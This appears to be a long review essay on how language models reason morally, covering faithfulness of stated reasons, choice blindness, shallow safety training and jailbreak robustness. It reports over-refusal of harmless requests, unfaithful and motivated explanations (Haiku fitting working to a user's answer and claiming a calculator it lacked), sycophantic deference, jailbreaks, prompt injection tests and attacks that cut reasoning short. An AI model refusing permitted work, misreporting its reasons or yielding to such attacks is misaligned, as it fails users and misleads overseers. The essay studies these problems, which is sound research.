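The farm and camera experiments suggest why reasoning doesn't shift models' answers in a single direction. Reasoning made models compare consequences in one and give up fuel to spare an animal in the other. In both, it led them to consider something they had tended to neglect when answering quickly. Thinking about reasons likewise made people more sensitive to moral norms in the experiments with the CNI model.

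### Moving between ethical theories

A model can appeal to several ethical theories in a single chain of thought. When asked whether a doctor should break a confidence, it might begin with the duty to keep a promise, then consider what a good doctor would do, and end with the harm that disclosure would prevent. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, measured these shifts between theories in GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 1,200 moral questions. They used another model to score each step of the reasoning by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories.

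The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of chains kept the same leading theory throughout. But the prompt required exactly four steps, and in the third the models had to consider the question from multiple perspectives. All three models became more utilitarian at that step. The theories also received nearly equal shares over a whole chain, so a small change in emphasis could change which theory led.

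In these switches, the model may be deliberating, weighing one consideration against another, or it may be running through stock arguments. The scoring model gave the switches low scores for justification, but human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 90 to be logical.

Chains of reasoning that kept to one moral theory matched the human labels about as often (63.8%) as chains that switched theories at every step (61.8%). Requiring models to use one theory lowered accuracy more. In a test of six OpenAI models, step-by-step reasoning gave 60.8% accuracy when the models could combine theories and 53.4% when they had to choose one. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was about 54% either way. Reasoning in steps helped only when the models could combine theories, which is some evidence that combining them was useful.

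### Emotional framing

Haidt holds that moral intuitions involve feeling. Most of the text that models learn from was written by people who judge this way, so models may have learned to associate emotional words with approval or blame. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* by adding an emotion to descriptions of contested acts. For instance, a narrator buying a puppy from a breeder might be "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each version from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, fully acceptable.

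Qwen-3-8B, a small model, rated acts 1.21 points higher on average with a positive emotion and 1.15 points lower with a negative one. Larger models' ratings generally changed less. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 points with a positive emotion and fell by 0.24 with a negative one, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell slightly with either kind.

Saim and Jiang also used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for an anniversary dinner is reasonable, but not if his brother has just died. Adding the same emotion to all four claims made the unreasonable ones score higher in up to 20% of sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 3 to 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

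Some of the shifts are reasonable. Remorse raised the ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them. A person might respond the same way, since remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong. Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the situations, and the average rating rose slightly with both kinds of emotion, from 3.82 to 4.02 with one and 4.07 with the other. Four raters are too few to show how people generally respond.

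The experiment also tests Haidt's theory only indirectly, because the theory concerns the feelings of the person judging, and the emotions in the experiment were the narrator's. Saim and Jiang did not compare models with reasoning turned on and off. But GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, reversed its judgments in 14 to 16% of the sets, so reasoning before answering does not by itself prevent emotional wording from changing a model's judgments.

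### What a low flip rate means

If turning reasoning on changes only 1% of a model's verdicts, the model may be reaching them intuitively and using the reasoning to justify them. Or it may be deliberating properly and reaching the same verdicts because the cases are easy. Both explanations predict a low rate of change on easy cases, so researchers need hard cases to tell them apart.

In Madur's results, reasoning changed four of 395 verdicts (about 1%) on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, and 21 of 105 (20%) on the 21 disputed scenarios. Reasoning thus seems to matter mainly when the question is close, as the starting-point hypothesis predicts. However, this is only a rough check. A verdict near a tie also changes more easily by chance, and Gemini and Claude together changed only one verdict on the disputed scenarios.

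The camera questions are a better test because the quick answer and the considered one differ. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of choosing the person or animal fell from 31% to 3%, whereas it should have stayed near 31% if the model's answers were fixed before it reasoned. The low rates on standard dilemmas therefore don't show that reasoning has no effect in general. They may partly reflect memorization, since trolley problems appear many times in every model's training data and a model can recall the usual answer with or without reasoning.

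Even on easy cases, both explanations may be partly right, because a model that doesn't need its reasoning may still use it. The quick answers may also partly result from deliberation practised during training, since all five of Madur's models were trained to reason.

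## Do the reasons a model gives explain its verdict?

A chain of thought can affect a verdict without accurately describing what led to it. Researchers call the match between the stated reasons for a verdict and its causes faithfulness. Faithfulness matters because people act on the stated reasons. If a model declines a request, saying "this could be used for fraud", the user may explain why no fraud is possible, but this helps only if the risk of fraud caused the refusal.

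### Influences that models leave out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can write fluent explanations that misrepresent what determined their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found the same in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* summarises both results and a more radical view from Kambhampati and colleagues, who regard chains of thought as a learned style of writing rather than a record of deliberation. That view is incomplete, because replacing a model's reasoning often changes its answer, including whether it refuses.

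Hint tests like Zaman and Srivastava's also suggest that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. But planted hints are unusual, and explanations might be more accurate when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models from four families to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was ever better on all four. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment).

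From each model's choices on 400 problems per topic, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave each attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on one attribute, each of *β*₁ to *β*₄ is the weight of that attribute, and *β*₀ is any general leaning towards the option labelled A. Suppose *β*₀ is 0 and a model's weights are 2 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The terms are 2, 1 and −2, which sum to 1, so the model should choose A about 73% of the time. Efficacy adds the most in A's favour, so if the model chooses A and names durability as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the estimate.

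The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the estimated main one only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most equally, compared with 11% in the quarter with the clearest leader. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

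To test which account was better, they took 314 choices where the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the problem. Removing the attribute estimated to matter most changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the language model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. Some choices would have changed anyway, since models don't always repeat themselves. Even so, a simple statistical model fitted from outside identified the more influential attribute in these cases more often than the language model did, whereas Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would.

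Reasoning first seems to help. In three of the four families, the named attribute matched the estimate more often with reasoning on. The average match rate rose from 48% to 64% for GPT-5-nano, from 70% to 78% for GPT-5-mini and from 60% to 69% for Qwen3-14B. It fell from 56% to 44% for Ministral-3-14B, but the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions of that model. None of these problems was a moral dilemma, although choosing a drug for patients is fairly close to one.

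### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how an unfaithful chain of thought arose inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.76) and multiplied this by five to get 4. To the user, this would look like independent confirmation of their answer.

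The attribution graph, however, showed that Haiku got the 0.8 from the user's 4 and the multiplication by five it was about to do. It had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find the number it needed. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by five, Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku wrote working that ended at the new one. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

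Haiku did not always reason this way. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it took the square root of 64, as it wrote in its working, and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. When asked for the cosine without any suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and appears to have guessed.

In the motivated case, Haiku wrote its working before its answer, but the user's suggestion had already settled the answer, so the order of the text does not show which came first. The same could happen with a moral question. A parent might tell a model that they have thought it over and decided it is fine to read their teenager's messages, and then ask for its view. The model could pick whatever considerations lead to that conclusion. This would be much harder to spot than a wrong cosine, because every consideration could be true and the fault would lie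 in which ones the model picked.

The sum is a somewhat artificial example, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. Their method could not explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer. The example shows that motivated reasoning happens in arithmetic, but not how often.

### Moral reasons before and after the verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the moral reasons models gave when they reasoned before choosing with those they gave when they chose first and then explained. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, social status and fitness.

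Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they concerned outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or what a person might contribute in future. The other eight were deontological, or duty-based, and included treating everyone equally and protecting the vulnerable. The share of consequentialist reasons was about 53% when models reasoned first and 62% when they explained afterwards, a difference of about nine points. On average, the reasons leaned slightly towards outcomes in both cases, although Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning as mainly duty-based before the choice and outcome-based after it.

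The order of reasoning and choosing also changed the models' choices, so the difference in their reasons need not mean that they decide on one basis and defend the decision on another. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Different choices call for different reasons. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals might cite the doctor's future contribution, which counts as consequentialist. If it saves the five criminals because every life has equal value, that counts as deontological. Models can therefore cite duties more often and also save more people.

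Samway and colleagues suspect that models which choose first rely on learned associations with kinds of people and then justify the choice. They may be right, but a better test would use only the dilemmas on which a model makes the same choice whether it reasons before or after choosing, so that a difference in its reasons could not come from a difference in its verdict.

They also found that how often models saved the larger group correlated more strongly with the reasons models gave before choosing than with the reasons they gave afterwards. We would expect this if the earlier reasons helped to produce the choice. But the correlation compares one model with another, so it cannot show what caused any particular verdict. A reason given before the answer can also be made up, as Haiku's cosine was.

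Reasoning first does not always lead models to give more duty-based reasons, either. In five of six pairs, a model trained to reason gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons than a similar ordinary model told to think step by step, though the difference was tiny in one of the five.

### Moral ventriloquism

A model may also have learned to talk about morality as thoughtful people do without that language having much effect on its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this moral ventriloquism and attributes it to alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave well. Preference training could plausibly have this effect, since it rewards explanations that raters like.

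The study gave its 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma about the drug, and had another model place each answer on Kohlberg's six-stage scale. Answers at the fourth stage appeal to law and social order, while those at the fifth and sixth appeal to rights and universal principles. About half of people's answers typically fall at the fourth stage, but only 10% of the models' answers did, and 86% were at the top two. Even Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically clear difference.

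These results show that models use elevated moral language, but they are much weaker evidence that alignment training caused it. One of the models, Qwen3-30B Coder, had extra training for programming and, according to the researchers, much less moral training than its general-purpose relatives. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek-R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. The models may have picked up the style in pretraining, from the many essays and textbooks that discuss Heinz in terms of rights and principles. The scoring may also be partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to write, and the judges had similar training.

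The researchers also argue that models which stay at the same stage on every dilemma cannot be responding to the dilemmas, but this doesn't follow. Two answers can both be based on rights and still involve different rights and reach different verdicts. A person with settled principles might score just as consistently.

The most direct evidence for ventriloquism is that some models gave high-stage arguments but chose actions the study classed as lower-stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large reasoning models. But Kohlberg scored people's arguments, not their choices. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of respect for the law or out of a universal principle about other people's property, so the refusal has no stage of its own. Arguments and choices also matched fairly well across all the models, with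 an association of 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues mention two other patterns from earlier research that could give a similar impression. In moral mimicry, a model adapts its justifications to who the user appears to be. In moral hypocrisy, the abstract principles it endorses don't fit its judgments of particular cases. Researchers could distinguish mimicry from ventriloquism by having conservative-sounding and progressive-sounding users ask the same question. A model engaged in mimicry should give the two groups different reasons, while one engaged in ventriloquism should answer both in the same lofty style. Because hypocrisy is a conflict between a model's principles and its verdicts, it could occur even if the stated reason for each verdict was faithful.

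In the camera experiments, adding a sentence to a model's reasoning changed many of its choices. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of ventriloquism, in which moral language has no connection to the choice. It fits better with a weaker form, in which models use moral language whether or not it affects the verdict in a given case. The researchers suggest testing this with dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action.

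### Choice blindness in the people who rate AI answers

Most of these studies have to infer whether a stated reason caused a choice, but a choice-blindness experiment can reveal stated reasons that did not cause it. Wu (2026) ran one in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 online workers doing the kind of rating that developers use in preference training. Each worker picked the better AI answer in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice on the next page and asked for a reason.

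The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One worker had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which included the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Such clear cases were a minority, as Wu's classification of the 200 written reasons shows.

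| What the worker wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped answer | 42 |
| Gave a reason too vague to assign to either | 71 |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the wrong answer. Another third could have been the workers' real reasons, because they may have written them from memory without reading the page closely. Many of their preferences were probably weak to begin with, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

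The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers and the software records the worker's original click. Wu's result is more worrying for developers who also collect written reasons and treat them as a record of why the worker chose an answer.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, whatever the cause of the errors. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered one small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

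### Choice blindness in models

Wu then gave 15 models a similar test. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained why. The next message falsely congratulated the model on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 had dismissed one answer as unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred that answer, the model praised the answer as focused and clear.

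In a second version, each model first replied with only the letter of its choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still caught nearly every false account. Wu concludes that some models had detected the falsehood by comparing it with their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves.

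The DeepSeek-R1 result is hard to interpret because Wu had removed the model's chain of thought, so any reasons it had worked through before choosing were missing from the conversation when it received the false account. A person would have had some memory of those reasons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates how much a model depends on what is written in the conversation. Researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The models made no choice at that point, and their later answers were spread across all ten. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the conversation and labelled it secret, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

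DeepSeek-R1 could still see the letter of its choice, so it could have contradicted the user. It could also have reread the two answers and formed a fresh preference, which may be how some of the other models caught the falsehood. It may have accepted the user's account more out of deference than because it failed to notice it was false. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. Many of the models that gave in had reliably caught the false account.

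The workers saw a false record of their choice, whereas the models saw a true record and a false claim about it. A closer copy of the human experiment would rewrite the model's first reply. All of these choices were about the quality of AI answers, so a different dataset would be needed to test whether models defend moral verdicts they never gave.

### Sticking to an answer already given

A model's earlier answer can also influence its later judgment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models factual questions with two options, such as the latitude of a town in Thailand. They then let the models answer again, usually with advice that supposedly came from a second model. They sometimes left the first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

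Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible to it and 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden. When given advice to switch, it changed its answer 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% of the time with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see.

The model was doing more than copying the answer it saw. On a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The model also wasn't treating just any earlier answer as evidence, because the effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time whether or not it could see it.

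These were questions of fact, but the result suggests how post-hoc reasoning might arise in a refusal. When a chat model opens with "I can't help with that," the verdict is part of its input for every later token. If that verdict affects the model as a visible answer about latitude does, the model should become more confident in the verdict before it writes any reasons. It would then already be inclined to support the verdict when it generates them.

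### Can a model be morally dumbfounded?

Psychologists disagree about how often people hold to a moral verdict while admitting they have no reason for it. Royzman and colleagues think this hardly ever happens. Researchers have done very few direct tests on models.

In *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) gave GPT-4 seven scenarios, most of them about taboos or broken promises. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. GPT-4 rated this 95 out of 100 for wrongness. When told that it harms nobody, GPT-4 lowered the score to 89. It conceded the point about harm, then cited disrespect for nature, what most people would think and the risk of food poisoning.

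Across the scenarios, GPT-4's scores always moved in the direction of the argument. Given only its justifications, GPT-4 could also predict the scores that went with them. Bonnay and Enguehard take this as a sign that its reasons and judgments cohere. But a model trained on many moral arguments could predict how severe the verdict accompanying a justification usually is, even if the justification did not produce the verdict.

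*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo acts of the kind Haidt used. The models condemned these acts slightly less than people do. Their verdicts followed ratings of how bothersome an act was rather than how harmful, as Haidt and his colleagues had found in people in 1993. This makes the verdicts look intuitive, though the models could have learned the pattern from what people write about such acts. GPT-5 often agreed to help with acts it had condemned, but it always refused in a comparison case with openly malicious intent.

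Neither study is a full test of dumbfounding. Bonnay and Enguehard offered GPT-4 a single counterargument, whereas Haidt's interviewer argued against every reason a student gave. Models also produce reasons so easily that they may never fall silent, as some of those students did, even if none of the reasons affects the verdict. In a better test, researchers would answer each reason in turn and then offer the model the options that McHugh and colleagues gave people, including "it's wrong, but I can't think of a reason". They would also need to check whether a model that picks this option is reporting a lack of reasons or giving way to the person arguing with it.

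## Which holds up better under adversarial pressure?

Someone who wants a model's help with a fraud can pressure it in at least three ways. They can disguise the request, hiding the facts on which the model's verdict depends. They can argue, with good or bad reasons, that helping would be right. Or they can insist without giving reasons, perhaps adding that experts disagree with the model. Researchers call a prompt written to get past a model's safety training a jailbreak, and they call a model robust if such prompts seldom work on it.

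A model could be perfectly robust by refusing everything. A fair comparison of intuition and deliberation therefore has to count the requests a model wrongly refuses, such as one from a genuine fraud investigator, as well as those it wrongly helps with.

### Safety training that reached only the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mostly changed how chat models began their answers. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2 and Gemma models. The Llama-2 chat model began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 97% with "I am unable".

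The researchers then tested the base models, which had no safety training. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests and Gemma's to 85%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text what tends to follow an apology. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it a few opening words, and a comparison of token probabilities suggested that it had largely done this.

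The protection was therefore weak. If an answer had already begun in a harmful way, the chance that the chat models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology rarely produces the harmful openings that could lose it reward.

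These models may still have detected the harm, since Chua and colleagues found that a model's harmfulness signal often rises while it writes a harmful answer. But they hadn't been trained to act on that signal after the first few words. Qi and colleagues gave a model some of this training, using answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several common attacks less effective.

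Later methods suppress unsafe answers more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that trains the model in stages. Across 200 unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the tokens about three times as much in total as ordinary training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 without it.

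*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) detects harm using what the model already represents. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. Harm was much easier to detect at this marker than at the words of the answer, and it became easier to detect as a harmful answer went on. A developer could use such a reading to stop the answer. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore came from how developers trained models at the time. A fast verdict can keep influencing an answer throughout if the model practices this in training.

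### Refusals that follow the wording

A learned reaction can also go wrong by responding to a request's words instead of its meaning. Researchers test for this with harmless requests that look harmful. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. Another model judges whether each answer is a refusal, and the score combines results from several sets of such requests, each imitating different kinds of harm.

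*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small, informal test in which four models had to turn 100 harmful queries into safe paraphrases. Adding “for AI safety research”, a phrase meant to reassure, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, did the task. Reasoning alone can't explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers.

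Training can make this problem much worse, even in reasoning models. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models standard safety training by reinforcement learning. The models came to resist nearly all harmful requests, including disguised ones, but their refusal rates for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 2–12% to 34–74%.

In the training run that Liu and colleagues traced, the reward came close to its maximum while refusals of harmless requests were still rising. They think the model first learned to associate refusal with the standard formatting of a chat message, and then with alarming words. These shortcuts already earned nearly full reward, so the little reward left to gain did not do much to teach the model to distinguish harmful from harmless intent. In a separate test, the share of attacks that the trained models resisted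 was about 7 to 13 percentage points lower when the usual formatting was missing.

To counter the effect of alarming words, the researchers hid each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the refusal depended on it. They had another model write harmless requests containing the most influential words. For example, a word from a request to attack a computer system might reappear in a question about defending one. During training, they rewarded helpful answers to these harmless requests. They also trained the models to respond the same way with and without the chat formatting.

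| Model | Safety training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None added | 46% | 2% |
| | Standard | 99.9% | 74% |
| | Revised | 97% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None added | 61% | 3% |
| | Standard | 99.5% | 42% |
| | Revised | 95% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 71% | 12% |
| | Standard | 99.6% | 34% |
| | Revised | 98% | 19% |

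Most of the reduction in over-refusal came from the harmless requests. Without them, the 7B model wrongly refused 70% of the test requests, almost as many as after standard training. The revised method lowered resistance to attacks by one to five points on the main tests, but it raised the 7B model's resistance to three other kinds of attack from 93% to 98%. Over-refusal would be far less common in ordinary use, because people chose these test requests to be confusing. But all three models write a chain of thought before they answer, and after standard training they still refused requests because of a single word.

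Wording can also mislead a model in the other direction. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models refused stated harms more reliably than harms they had to infer, and that more reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

### How reasoning can see through a disguise

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment partly to reduce both kinds of error, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. It tested o1 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a standard set of jailbreaks and on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. According to the company, o1 resisted more jailbreaks than the other models while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also did well on kinds of safety problems its training had not covered.

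OpenAI's example of the pornographic website illustrates how reasoning might help a model work out what the user wants and apply the right rule. The user had encoded the request and added instructions meant to stop the model from revealing what the request said, so o1 had to decode the message before it could apply the policy. It did both in its chain of thought, where it also noted that the user seemed to be trying to trick it. A model that had to answer immediately would have had to do all of this in its activations.

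The comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from reasoning at the time of the request, because the four models were also trained differently. Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same open models, and found no such improvement on both kinds of error. Part of o1's improvement may therefore have come from what it learned about the policy in training, which could also improve its first reactions.

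### More time to reason

OpenAI researchers later attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long each model reasoned (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what to expect.

Many of the tests had clear right answers. In one, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and had been told to ignore text designed to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page in which an attacker had planted instructions. For an attack of a given strength, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On some arithmetic tests the rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

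The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. The testers did not know which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The benefit did not grow steadily, and a persistent person could expect to succeed eventually even at the highest level.

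Zaremba and colleagues then tried each successful attack on the other four reasoning levels. These attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the attacks used on the lowest level had all beaten the model when it reasoned more, while those used on the highest level had beaten it only when it reasoned less.

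An AI attacker that could rephrase requests for information with both good and bad uses kept succeeding within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this mostly to the scoring. The attacker tended to remove any sign of bad intent, and OpenAI's policy might well allow an answer to the reworded request, but the grader still compared the answer with the original harmful request. Some of these apparent failures may have been correct decisions to help.

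Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not clarify a vague one. Similarly, a longer chain of thought is unlikely to settle whether a policy allows general information that somebody could misuse.

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which brings back the weaknesses of a hurried answer. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can partly defend against it by using a monitor to flag requests that receive unusually little reasoning.

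### What reasoning builds on

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when attackers could not access the reasoning. When they could, robustness consistently fell as the models reasoned more. A likely explanation is that a longer chain of thought contains more text in which something harmful can appear, even if the final answer is safe. A model that considers a dangerous request in detail before refusing may have already written the dangerous part.

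The benefit of reasoning also depends on what a model has already learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain this. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions on an attacked input if the parts of that input resemble its training data. If they are right, training a model's first reactions to withstand attacks should also make its later reasoning more useful, and reasoning would do little to make up for poor first reactions.

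Pathmanathan and Huang trained small student models on larger models' safety reasoning, but the students kept some of the original model's unsafe behaviors even after reinforcement learning. The evidence is that choosing the answer least like the original model's still reduced successful attacks by 22 to 48% after that stage, depending on the benchmark.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tried choosing the answer a student was most certain of out of eight, a method that works well in mathematics. Before the reinforcement stage, this made attacks succeed 46 to 87% more often than taking a single answer. The answers the students were most certain of were often their least safe, perhaps because their older tendencies were more firmly established than their new reasoning. These models had at most 14 billion weights and learned from models made by companies other than OpenAI, so the results may not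 apply to OpenAI's own models.

A model's reasoning can undermine a sound first reaction. In Yong and Bach's study, models recognised that requests were harmful and then excused them by imagining innocent purposes. Some models are on course to refuse until the last few tokens before the answer. An attacker who can influence the reasoning gets another chance to change the verdict with each additional step.

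### What companies' own tests measure

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests cover newer and much more capable models, but they seldom separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the public service's filters, so the results measure the model's own behaviour.

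OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks about cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap may overstate the progress, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreaks in the system card specifically to beat earlier models, which the company says lowers those models' scores. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

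The company also tested Astra against attackers that could read its replies and adjust their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt. This is a demanding standard, as a simple calculation shows. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the model withstands *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of withstanding ten attempts, but only a 37% chance of withstanding a hundred. A real attacker learns from each failed attempt, so the true chances could be lower. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

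OpenAI attributes much of this progress to training against automated attackers. That training may have improved Astra's first reactions, its reasoning or both. We can learn even less about long deliberation from earlier published scores, because OpenAI ran all its safety tests for the August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings. It chose those settings because they reflect how most people use the model. The scores therefore mainly measure verdicts the model reached after little or no reasoning.

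Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 reliably avoided harmful answers to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also found that the model underlying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 seldom refused harmless requests about users' wellbeing or other policy subjects, but that some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. A low refusal rate is not enough on such subjects, because a reply can be harmful even if it doesn't help anyone do wrong.

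Reasoning has a better record than intuition against disguised requests when the policy is clear and the model already has robust safety training. It can identify what the user is asking for, which a reaction to particular words cannot do. The evidence on wrongful refusals is more mixed. OpenAI's o1 wrongly refused fewer requests than models that answered immediately, but the models that Liu and colleagues trained refused many harmless requests despite reasoning first. The choice of requests used in training seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

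### Arguing with the model

Resistance to argument is harder to test than resistance to disguised requests, because a model should sometimes change its answer. If a user explains that they investigate fraud and need to recognise a particular scheme, a refusal may no longer be right. Researchers therefore need to know whether good arguments move a model more than bad ones, which they can't learn just by counting how often it gives way.

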